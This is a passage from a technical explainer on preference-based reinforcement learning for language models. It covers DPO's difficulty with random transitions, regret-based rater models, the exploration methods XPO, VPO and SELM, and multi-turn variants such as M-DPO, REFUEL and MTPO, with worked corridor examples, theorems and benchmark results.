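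*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a common alternative that needs only one sample. Alongside the value functions, the learner keeps a second set of functions. It finds the smallest squared gap any of these achieves and subtracts it as an estimate of the variance. This works only if the second set is rich enough to match the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, R(s,a) plus the average value of the next state, for every candidate reward and value function. That is a much stronger assumption than including the true value function among the candidates. The learner also has to solve one optimisation problem inside another.

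For deterministic transitions, Chen and colleagues can drop the second set of functions and the separate reward model, because the difference Q(s,a) − V(s′) already gives the reward for each step. Their guarantees for the two settings need a similar number of episodes, which grows in proportion to a measure of coverability and to 1/ε². In this analysis, random transitions therefore mainly require stronger assumptions and harder computation. Xie and colleagues similarly explain that DPO's simple loss is sufficient because deterministic transitions remove the double-sampling problem.

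### Is the rater judging the outcome or the decision?

All of this assumes that the rater compares results. But somebody who watches the robot gamble on a door that is often shut might call it a bad decision even when the door turns out to be open. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a model of preferences based on this kind of judgment. They define the *regret* of a trajectory as the total amount by which its actions fell short of the best available ones:

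$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big( V^{\star}(s_h) - Q^{\star}(s_h, a_h) \big), \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

V⋆ and Q⋆ are the values under the best policy without a KL penalty. This regret is for a single trajectory, unlike the regret a learner accumulates over all its rounds. Q⋆ averages over the possible next states, so luck does not affect the regret. Going right has a regret of 0 and going left has a regret of 0.8, whether or not the door was open. A rater who compares runs by regret prefers the left run with probability σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31, and DPO trained on those choices fits −0.8, the correct value.

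DPO's formula therefore suits a rater who judges decisions. Apart from the KL penalty, the log-ratio and this rater's choices both measure advantages. Rafailov and colleagues point to Contrastive Preference Learning, an existing method that uses regret-based preferences to fit a policy directly without requiring deterministic transitions.

If transitions are deterministic, regret and summed reward give identical predictions for complete trajectories that begin in the same state, so training a language model to answer single prompts doesn't require choosing between them. The predictions differ when chance affects which state follows an action, and also when raters see short clips that end before the task does.

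Knox and colleagues also argue that preferences based on summed reward may not reveal the best action. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10, with equal probability. A perfectly consistent rater who compares rewards will always rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. This ranking is the same whether the prize is 11, which makes the risk worthwhile, or 9, which does not, so even unlimited data would not show which action is better. The reward model in the corridor example avoided this problem only because the rater was inconsistent at the rate the Bradley-Terry model assumes. By contrast, Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based preferences over all possible pairs always identify the best policies, with or without noise.

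But a rater who judges decisions needs to know the odds. If the rater wrongly thinks the door is open 80% of the time, going left looks like the better decision, and the robot will learn that mistake no matter how many trips it has made itself. Even consistent judgments that right is better don't help the robot much in deciding what to do after somebody repairs the door. A robot that has learned the rewards 7, 5 and 0 can recalculate with the new odds. If the repaired door is open 80% of the time, going left is worth 5.6 on average, so the robot should switch.

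### What the experiments found

Knox and colleagues tested both models on small simulated grids with random outcomes. A safe cell gave a reward of 50, and risky cells gave either a high or a low reward with equal probability. Each move subtracted 1. The learner received 3,000 comparisons of three-step clips, with the preferences generated by the same model it then used for learning. The table shows how many of the ten tasks for each pair of high and low rewards led to a learned policy close to the best.

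| Risky payoffs | Average | Regret | Summed reward, consistent labels | Summed reward, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +1,000 or −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +100 or −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Regret succeeded in every task, with both consistent and noisy labels. Summed reward failed where the right choice depended on how large an extreme payoff was, not just on its rank. The third row is weak evidence about either model, because the gamble and the safe cell are worth almost the same. The ten successes with noisy labels in the last row are hard to interpret. A Bradley-Terry rater almost never makes a mistake when rewards differ by 50 or more, so the noise should provide very little information about how bad −1,000 is.

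Each learner in this experiment received labels from its own preference model, so the results show how much information the two kinds of preference carry, but not which kind people give. To test that, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret model gave people's choices a geometric average probability of about 56%, against 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. People evidently cared about where a clip left the vehicle as well as the reward along the way, but because the transitions were deterministic, the data can't show whether they would excuse a bad outcome caused by chance.

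In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change what people judge by changing the question. In a deterministic task with nine people per group, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and their choices moved slightly but significantly toward summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

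They then repeated the experiment with chance involved. The vehicle could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random, which was worth the risk far from the goal but not close to it. Each group had ten people. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect, and the policies learned from those answers were not consistently better than the control group's. Another group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, even when that was due to luck. Instead, their choices moved significantly toward the regret model.

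With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a developer can make DPO safe for random environments by asking raters to judge decisions. Training raters may work better. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate regret, their choices followed the regret model much more closely, but the task was deterministic and the effect disappeared when people moved to a new task.

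Real raters probably judge a mix of outcomes and decisions. In the corridor example, DPO would rank the corridors correctly if at least 14% of the judgments were about the decision, though it would still underestimate the difference between them. The example is close to the point where the ranking reverses, and larger stakes would require a different share. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgment, because comparing outcomes shows that winning the lottery is better than losing, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

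## Optimistic exploration for deterministic transitions

When transitions are deterministic, the starting state and the actions fully determine the trajectory, so the DPO loss can use a policy's log-ratio in place of the trajectory's reward. Xie and colleagues used this to build optimism into online DPO. Their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the loss. It needs no separate reward model and no explicit estimate of the learner's uncertainty, which is very hard to get for a large neural network.

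### How XPO works

The learner starts with the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. It receives a starting state, such as a prompt. It draws one trajectory from its current policy and a second one, written τ̃, from the reference policy.
2. The rater picks the better of the two.
3. The learner adds the labelled pair to all the earlier ones.
4. It computes its next policy by minimising the DPO loss L(π) over all these pairs, plus a bonus term:

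$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\left\{ \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde\tau^{(i)}) + L(\pi) \right\}$$

The number α sets the strength of the bonus. After the last round, the learner keeps the policy with the highest J_β, which it can estimate on validation data.

With α = 0, the algorithm is online DPO except that the second trajectory comes from the reference policy. With α > 0, the learner also tries to make the reference policy's responses less likely, including those the rater liked. Because probabilities sum to one, this shifts the policy toward responses the reference policy rarely produces, until comparisons show that the rater prefers others.

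### Why the extra term is optimism

If π⋆ is the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, the identity behind DPO gives V(s₁) = r(τ) − β log(π⋆(τ)/π_ref(τ)) for every trajectory τ. The answer is the same whichever trajectory we use, so we can average over those of the reference policy:

$$V(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^\star(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

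If we suppose that a candidate policy is the best one, the formula gives the value that the learner could achieve. The first term, the reference policy's average reward, is the same for every candidate, so the implied value is highest for the candidate that gives the reference policy's trajectories the lowest log-probability. The bonus favours this candidate. Because the formula measures value from a fixed baseline, the learner can't make its estimate more optimistic just by adding a constant to every reward.

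In the corridor example where online DPO got stuck, a quick delivery on the left is worth 1 and a slow one on the right is worth 1/2. β is 0.05, and the reference policy goes left 8% of the time. If the reference policy is the best one, both corridors must be equally good, and the achievable value is no higher than the reference policy's average reward. The other candidate, which I will call the bold policy, goes left more than 99.9% of the time. If it is the best one, left must be better by 1/2, and the achievable value is 0.33 above that average.

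Suppose both runs in the first round go right. The DPO loss is then 0.69 for both candidate policies, so online DPO stalls. But the bold policy gives going right a much lower probability, so any positive α favors the bold policy, and the robot almost certainly goes left in the second round.

The learner must also be able to abandon a wrong guess. If the two corridors were equally good, then in each round the bonus would favour the bold policy by about 6.7α and the comparisons would count against it by about 0.028, so the robot would abandon the left corridor only if α were below about 0.004.

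Even a small α lets the robot recover from a misleading first comparison. Suppose left is better, α is 0.001, and the rater prefers the slow delivery the first time the robot tries both corridors. The robot goes back to the reference policy. Each further round in which both runs go right adds the same DPO loss to both policies but adds 0.0075 to the bold policy's advantage, so the robot tries left again after about 35 such rounds. At β = 0.01, with α reduced in proportion, the wait is the same, while online DPO could wait 134,000 rounds.

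### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for XPO has four main assumptions:

- Transitions are deterministic after the starting state, although the learner need not know them in advance.
- The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and total reward lies between 0 and R_max.
- The set of allowed policies Π contains the best policy for the KL-regularised objective. Theorists call this *policy realizability*.
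- For every allowed policy and every trajectory, the log-ratio log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β, for some number V_max.

Xie and colleagues expect V_max to be at most roughly R_max for policies built by exponentiating a value function. V_max is 0.375 in the corridor example.

Under the fourth assumption, no allowed policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy, although the paper describes XPO as exploring outside the support of the initial model. The theorem therefore covers responses that are extremely rare under the initial model, but not ones that are impossible. An allowed policy can still make a rare response much more likely. With V_max = 1 and β = 0.05, it can increase the response's probability by a factor of almost 500 million.

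Under these assumptions, and with a suitable α, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi| T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor, T is the number of rounds, and |Π| is the number of allowed policies. The result extends to infinite policy sets. The suitable α is proportional to β and shrinks roughly like 1/√T. For a fixed reward range, reaching a gap of ε requires on the order of C_cov log|Π|/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms of T.

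The theorem's bound has no exp(1/β) factor, so β can shrink as T grows. The theorem therefore also gives a guarantee for the reward without the penalty.

The factor exp(2R_max) reflects how hard it is to estimate large differences in reward from comparisons. The number of comparisons scales with its square, which is about 55 when R_max is 1 and about 500 million when R_max is 5. Xie and colleagues considered this factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but later work has removed it.

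Coverability can also be large, because XPO measures it over whole trajectories. Suppose the robot passes 20 junctions in a row, and at each one it can take either of two corridors to the next. There are about a million routes, so coverability is also about a million if every policy is allowed. For problems small enough to list every state, a more general version of the theorem replaces coverability with a quantity on the order of H × states × actions, which is 800 in this building. This doesn't help with language models, because two different texts never lead to the same state.

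For a language model, log|Π| is also enormous. A crude count for 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each gives about 9 × 10¹⁰. Developers can't use the theorem to calculate how many labels to buy. It is most useful for understanding how the need for data grows, and particularly which quantities it does not grow with.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof starts from an exact formula for how far a policy π falls short of the best policy. Let Δ(τ) = β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) − r(τ), which is the error in the reward that the policy implies for τ, up to a constant. Then

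$$J_\beta(\pi^\star) - J_\beta(\pi) = \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(\tau) - \log\pi^\star(\tau)\big]}_{\text{optimism term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta(\tau)]}_{\text{reward-error term}}$$

J_β(π) is minus the average of Δ under π, and J_β(π⋆) is V(s₁), which the previous formula expresses as an average over the reference policy's trajectories. Adding and subtracting the average of β log π(τ) then gives the result.

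The optimism term is positive when the value implied by π is too low, and the XPO bonus counteracts this underestimation. The reward-error term measures how much π overestimates, on average, the difference in reward between one of its own runs and a run of the reference policy, which is the same kind of pair that XPO shows the rater.

The two ways of being wrong in the corridor example, with β = 0.05, look like this:

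| True situation | Learner's policy | Optimism term | Reward-error term | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better by 1/2 | Reference policy | 0.334 | 0 | 0.334 |
| Both are equally good | Bold policy | −0.334 | 0.459 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the reward-error term is zero because it compares the reference policy with itself, so the optimism term accounts for the whole shortfall. The policy misjudges the two corridors, but only pairs with one run in each corridor can reveal this. These make up about 15% of the policy's pairs here, and almost none when β is 0.01. In the second row, the whole shortfall comes from an error that the rater's choices will expose.

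The DPO loss keeps the error small on past pairs, but the formula involves the pairs that the new policy will generate. The proof uses coverability to limit how often a policy can be accurate on all the old pairs and wrong on the new ones. The resulting bound has one term that grows with α and is multiplied by coverability, and another that multiplies the error on past pairs by 1/α. Choosing α to balance the two terms gives the 1/√T rate.

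The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in step 4 of every round, which may be hard. The bonus makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a suboptimal policy. Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. When β is larger than about R_max, the problem becomes convex for policies that are log-linear in a set of features, but exploration adds little in that case. Still, the objective is differentiable, so developers can apply their usual training methods to it. Earlier optimistic algorithms of similar generality required solving constrained problems that weren't differentiable.

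### The experiment with Llama-3-8B

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They ran three iterations, each with a large batch of pairs, and took the labels from a preference model instead of people. The main baseline, iterative DPO, was the same procedure with α = 0.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are automatic chat benchmarks that report win rates, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

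| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, first iteration | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, first iteration | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| Iterative DPO, third iteration | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, third iteration | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Iterative DPO with four times as many responses | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

After three iterations, XPO led by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. But Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on both benchmarks, so these leads could be chance. On the maths benchmark, iterative DPO ended up below the starting model and XPO did not, but there is no estimate of seed variation for that benchmark.

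The last row shows a model from earlier work that generated eight responses per prompt and had the best and worst compared. This is a simple way to get varied pairs without a bonus. The model beat XPO on AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K but lost on Arena-Hard, and it needed four times as many generated responses.

None of these benchmarks measures whether XPO found good responses that the starting model almost never gives, which is the advantage the theorem describes. The ICLR 2025 version of the paper has no experiment in its main text, and in it Xie and colleagues call their focus "purely theoretical".

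### Two similar methods from the same week

In May 2024, two other groups independently proposed adding similar bonuses to DPO. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, started from reward functions instead of policies. Their method, VPO, looks for a reward function that explains the comparisons well and would also allow a high score:

$$\min_r \; \big\{ \ell(r) - \alpha J^\star(r) \big\}$$

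Here ℓ(r) is the usual loss for fitting a reward function to comparisons, and J⋆(r) is the best KL-regularised score any policy could achieve if r were correct.

As it stands, this has no sensible solution, because adding a constant to every reward raises J⋆(r) without changing ℓ(r). Cen and colleagues therefore choose a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal, and consider only reward functions whose average under that policy is zero. The formula for the best policy then turns J⋆(r) into an average log-ratio, and the reward function drops out:

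$$\min_\pi \left\{ L(\pi) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right] \right\}$$

If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is essentially the XPO objective with α scaled differently. Reversing the sign of the bonus gives a pessimistic method for offline learning, where no new data can correct a mistake. This method keeps the policy close to the calibration policy.

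The choice of calibration policy matters because online VPO pushes the learner away from it. In the corridor example, calibrating on the reference policy gives the bold policy an advantage of 0.33. Calibrating on a policy that takes each corridor half the time reduces the advantage to about 0.125. If the calibration policy nearly always went left, the bonus would favour the reference policy by 0.125 and discourage the robot from trying the better corridor. The calibration policy should therefore represent familiar behaviour. XPO allows a similar choice, since its theorem still holds if the second trajectory comes from another fixed policy. In another variant, the second trajectory comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy, so the bonus pushes the learner away from what it has already tried.

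The third method is Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), by Zhang and colleagues. Cen and colleagues interpret both SELM and XPO as VPO with other choices of calibration policy. The main differences are in what the three groups proved:

| Method | Problems covered by the analysis | Guarantee on the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Many steps, deterministic transitions, general policy classes | Yes, with no factor exponential in 1/β |
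| VPO (online) | One choice per prompt, rewards linear in known features | Yes, but exponential in 1/β |
| SELM | One choice per prompt | None |

This comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who are not neutral. One design difference is that online VPO, like online DPO, draws both responses from the current policy, so it could still produce mostly identical pairs if that policy becomes nearly deterministic. Cen and colleagues report that VPO performed better on summarisation and on ARC-Challenge, a question-answering benchmark. According to Xie and colleagues, the SELM experiments also found benefits from exploration.

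### Turning differences of values into a reward model

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea without a reference policy or a KL penalty. In their setting, the learner receives one numerical reward for each complete trajectory and never sees which steps earned it. Their Algorithm 2, for deterministic transitions, needs only a set of candidate value functions. A candidate f gives a predicted value f_h(s,a) for each action at each step h, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The reward for a step must then be the value of the action minus the value of the state it leads to, so f also predicts the total reward of any trajectory:

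$$R^f(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[ f_h(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a} f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a) \Big]$$

In each round, the learner picks the candidate with the best combination of a high starting value and a good fit to the rewards so far:

$$f^{(t)} = \arg\max_f \left\{ \lambda \max_a f_1(s_1,a) - \sum_{i<t} \big( R^f(\tau^{(i)}) - r^{(i)} \big)^2 \right\}$$

The number λ sets the strength of the optimism. The learner then runs once, taking the action with the highest predicted value at every step, and adds the trajectory and its reward to the data.

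On such a run, the intermediate values cancel and R^f(τ) equals the predicted starting value, so the run's reward directly shows whether the optimistic prediction was right. Suppose f predicts that going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 1/2. If the robot goes left and receives 1, the prediction was right. If it receives 1/2, the squared error is 0.25, and every repeat adds another 0.25. Another candidate that values both corridors at 1/2 has no error, but its starting value is lower by 1/2. The robot switches to it after about 2λ runs.

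Because transitions are deterministic, Chen and colleagues don't need separate reward functions or the second set of functions that their algorithm for random transitions uses to avoid the double-sampling problem. The learner solves an ordinary maximisation problem and makes one run per round instead of H.

What remains is the assumption that one of the candidates is close to the true value function. Their Theorem 2 then guarantees an average shortfall of at most ε after a number of rounds on the order of

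$$\frac{C'_{\mathrm{cov}}\, H^4 \log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where N measures the size of the set of candidates, total reward is at most 1, and logarithms of T are left out. C′_cov is coverability averaged over starting states. It counts state-action pairs at each step instead of whole trajectories, so it is only 2 in the building with 20 junctions, where the trajectory-level measure is about a million. The factor H⁴ is 160,000 there, so the bound is still large.

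Chen and colleagues do not extend this algorithm to comparisons, only their algorithm for random transitions. One could replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between two predicted rewards, but the starting value would again need a baseline.

XPO nearly fills this gap. For a policy built from a value function, β times the log-ratio of a trajectory equals the sum of the same value differences, minus the starting value. The only change is that the KL-regularised value of a state replaces the value of its best action. Xie and colleagues note that, with an appropriate α and log-linear policies, their objective approaches a standard form of optimism over value functions as β goes to zero.

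Both methods become unreliable when transitions are random. In the risky corridor example, the true value differences add up to 4.2 for any run on the left, but the robot receives either 7 or 0. With numerical rewards, a squared-error fit to many such runs would still converge to the correct average. Fitting to comparisons doesn't guarantee this, which is why DPO ranked the two corridors in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues therefore limit their claims to deterministic transitions and write that "without further modifications, the DPO objective is not suitable for stochastic dynamics".

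## How deterministic-transition methods fare in conversations and tool use

A language model writing a single answer satisfies the restriction to deterministic transitions, but in a conversation or tool call, a user or program writes the next part of the text. If a user could reply in several ways, the same answer can lead to different states, and the luck term from the safe and risky corridors returns.

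Developers have adapted DPO to conversations and tool use anyway, and the adapted versions usually beat plain DPO. The gain could come from a loss that suits the problem better, training data drawn from the current policy, or deliberate exploration. Most experiments change more than one of these at once.

### Code interpreters

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve maths problems by writing Python code and reading its output, for up to six rounds. Their derivation contains the same luck term, and they show that its typical size depends on how much the value of the next state varies once the model has written its code. They set the term to zero because the same code after the same history gives the same output. This assumption is reasonable for algebra but would fail for a program that draws random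 numbers or reads a live website. For conversations with a person or another model, they warn that their loss is biased and cannot lead to the best policy.

Without the luck term, their multi-turn DPO loss (M-DPO) differs from ordinary DPO only in that it adds up the log-ratios of the tokens the model wrote and skips those the interpreter returned, which is known as *masking*. The usual shortcut treats the whole transcript as one long response, so training also changes how well the model predicts the interpreter's error messages. Xiong and colleagues made the same change to KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

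In each of three iterations, the current model produced 20 solutions per problem and the previous iteration's model produced 10. A program checked the final answers and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an open-weight model, solved on GSM8K and on the harder MATH benchmark.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5 | 46.1 |
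| Iterative DPO without masking | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| M-DPO, first iteration | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| M-DPO, third iteration | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| M-DPO, third iteration, current model's samples only | 83.1 | 49.5 |

Masking added a little over 2 points on each benchmark, and between 1.1 and 2.5 points on three other models. The gain came from correcting which tokens count in the objective, not from correcting for luck.

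The second and third iterations together also added a little over 2 points. Each iteration updated the reference policy as well as the data, so fresh data alone can't explain this gain. When Xiong and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed, the final model solved 79.9% and 48.0%, less than M-DPO had reached after one iteration.

Mixing in the older model's solutions is the closest this experiment comes to deliberate exploration. It added 0.8 points on GSM8K, which could easily be chance with 1,319 test problems, and 1.7 on MATH. The older model makes the data more varied, but the learner doesn't choose solutions for how informative they might be. The theoretical version of the algorithm has an exploration policy that targets uncertainty about both rewards and transitions, and the algorithm's regret guarantee covers random transitions. The experiments replace that policy with the mixture.

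Two other results suggest that the training had an exploration problem. With β = 0.01, the model improved most in the first iteration, but its solutions quickly became less varied and later gains were smaller, so β = 0.1 gave the best final model. Given more than 16 attempts at each problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the starting model. Training made correct solutions more frequent but added few that the starting model could not already produce.

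### A reweighted loss that still ignores luck

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tried to correct the objective for agents in changing environments. They penalize differences in how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state-action pair, rather than differences in their choices in each state. This gives a formula with one constant for all states. Dividing each trajectory's total by its discounted length then makes the constant cancel, even between trajectories of different lengths. The resulting DPO loss gives earlier actions more weight.

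The formula assumes that an agent can choose how often it visits each state. If the delivery robot collects its reward at the door, the formula implies that the robot would find the door open far more often than the actual odds allow. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in changing multi-turn environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective", but call their own a good approximation. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated shopping, science and household tasks.

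In the risky corridor example, the robot makes only one decision, so the reweighting has no effect. The loss reduces to ordinary DPO and still favours the wrong corridor.

### Finishing the conversation twice

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, object to the usual way of applying DPO to conversations, which treats everything before the last turn as a fixed prompt and trains only the final reply. The earlier replies in the training data come from another policy, but in use the model has to continue from its own earlier replies. Training only on the last turn also can't teach the model to ask a question now that will help three turns later.

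Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current policy π_t talks to a user until a randomly chosen turn, reaching state *s*.
2. It writes two alternative replies, *y* and *y*′, and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations, τ and τ′.
4. The learner fits its next policy by least squares, so that the difference in log-ratios matches the difference in scores:

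$$\min_{\pi} \sum \left( \frac{1}{\eta}\left[ \log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)} \right] - \big[ r(\tau) - r(\tau') \big] \right)^2$$

The number 1/η plays the role of β, with the current policy as the reference.

A least-squares fit converges to the average, so lucky and unlucky continuations balance out. In the risky corridor, the fit would recover the correct difference of −0.8. The DPO variants in these experiments instead count whichever conversation scored higher as the winner. Left would win whenever the door was open, which is 60% of the time, and with β = 1 the robot would also go left 60% of the time.

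REFUEL needs numerical scores, so it depends on a reward model. It also has to rewind the conversation, which for a language model only means supplying the earlier text again. But a real user cannot reply to the second version as if the first had never happened.

The main experiment therefore used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the user while training the much smaller Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 judged 500 five-turn conversations against those of the untrained model. REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6% over the five turns, compared with 45.8% to 53.7% for four DPO variants. Three of the four did better than REFUEL on the first turn, but by the fifth REFUEL's win rate was 58.6% and the best of theirs was 52.4%. REFUEL also did better than Llama-3.1-70B on the last two turns.

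The baselines build up to REFUEL one change at a time. The fourth row uses REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same least-squares loss.

| Method | Average win rate (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, recorded replies | 45.8 | |
| DPO, last turn, fresh replies | 51.6 | On-policy data |
| DPO, every turn | 52.7 | Objective |
| REBEL, every turn | 54.2 | Objective |
| REFUEL | 56.6 | On-policy data |

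On-policy data accounts for about 8 of the 11 points and the objective accounts for the rest, though making the changes in a different order would divide the gain differently. The steps of one or two points are also uncertain, because a win rate from 500 conversations has a standard error of about 2 points.

The same results provide a rough test of whether averaging out luck matters. When training covers only the last turn, no user reply follows, so there is no luck to average out. In that case, replacing DPO's loss with REBEL's changed the average win rate by between −0.1 and +1.0 points. When training covers every turn, the same replacement raised it by 1.5 points. A larger gain is expected if averaging out luck helps, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

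Gao and colleagues also ran experiments in which the user's questions were fixed in advance, so the assistant's replies could not affect them. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, compared with 73.4% for the best method that trained on only the last turn. Part of its advantage therefore does not depend on users being unpredictable.

REFUEL samples from its current policy, so none of its gain comes from deliberate exploration. It is guaranteed only to match policies that the training data already covers. Gao and colleagues write that policy-gradient methods in general "cannot do strategic exploration".

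### Judging whole conversations

A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may look worse than one that answers immediately, until the rater sees what the user says next. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore have the rater compare two complete conversations. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), trains a policy against itself without using the Bradley-Terry model. The value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one from the current policy, averaged over everything the user might say, minus a KL penalty.

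MTPO has been proven to converge even with random transitions when the problem is small enough to compute these values exactly. Apart from the effect of the penalty, it reaches a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

This policy need not have the highest average reward. In the risky corridor, left beats right in 53% of comparisons, so MTPO would lean left, as DPO does. This is the intended result for MTPO, which is designed to win comparisons regardless of how bad the losses are. A developer who cares about the size of the losses would do better with the multi-turn RLHF method in the same paper, which fits a reward function to complete conversations. That method would lean right if the rewards were accurate.

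To test the algorithms, Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. Google's Gemini Ultra model wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who prefers, for example, discussions or hands-on activities. The teacher does not initially know this preference. Smaller language models then learned to play the two roles, and Gemini used a written description of good teaching to choose the better of two conversations.

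Multi-turn RLHF beat its single-turn version in 60% of comparisons, with another model as the judge and three training runs per method. Both methods optimise a fitted reward, so this gain comes mainly from judging whole conversations. MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF in 57%, which Shani and colleagues attribute to the change of objective.

MTPO-τ, a variant of MTPO that generates conversations from a blend of the current and reference policies, beat MTPO 56% of the time. Shani and colleagues suspect that ordinary MTPO becomes nearly deterministic and then compares almost identical conversations, a problem that can also stall online DPO. If they are right, MTPO-τ does better because its data is more varied. But the blend adds variety everywhere, not just where the learner has something to learn, so it is at most a weak form of deliberate exploration.

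With the largest models and Gemini as the judge, MTPO-τ beat single-turn RLHF 95% of the time. Gemini also supplied the training preferences, so this result measures how well the teacher learned Gemini's preferences.

In a second environment, a car dealer tries to get the highest price, and simulated preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. After learning from preference data, MTPO earned an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF and 58.4 for an algorithm trained directly on the prices. Aiming to win comparisons evidently didn't lower MTPO's reward there. DPO wasn't tested in either environment, so the experiments don't show how much its error hurts performance in conversation.

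### Using the log-ratio to score decisions

Oh and colleagues interpret the log-ratio as an action's advantage instead of its reward. With random transitions, recovering the reward would also require the values of the states, which cannot be determined from the two policies. The log-ratio still gives the advantage, because the advantage already averages over the next states. They call this the *progress advantage* and estimate it by comparing the probabilities a model gives an action before and after reinforcement learning.

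They use it to score finished trajectories, without any training. On four benchmarks involving tool calls, online shopping and customer service, Qwen3.5-9B made eight attempts at each task. Choosing the attempt with the highest score gave an average success rate of 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 67.5% for a perfect choice. The gain involved no new training data or exploration. It may be slightly overstated, because they chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, though they report that a single fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

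A smaller experiment tested the score on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, where moves are deterministic, the score picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every starting position when it used the true reference policy. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, it beat random choice but fell far short of perfect selection. The theory predicts this. In the risky corridor, both left runs get the same score, whether the robot delivers its parcel or gets stuck. Because the score rates decisions, it can't identify the lucky run as perfect selection can.

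The progress advantage does not fix DPO, because it assumes that the trained policy is already optimal for its KL-regularised objective, and DPO on outcome comparisons may never reach that optimum. Oh and colleagues note that they can't check how close published models are to this optimum. Token-level scores may also be noisy. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that unpredictable users increase the variance of these scores, and proposes rewards for whole turns instead.

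### The missing test of an exploration bonus

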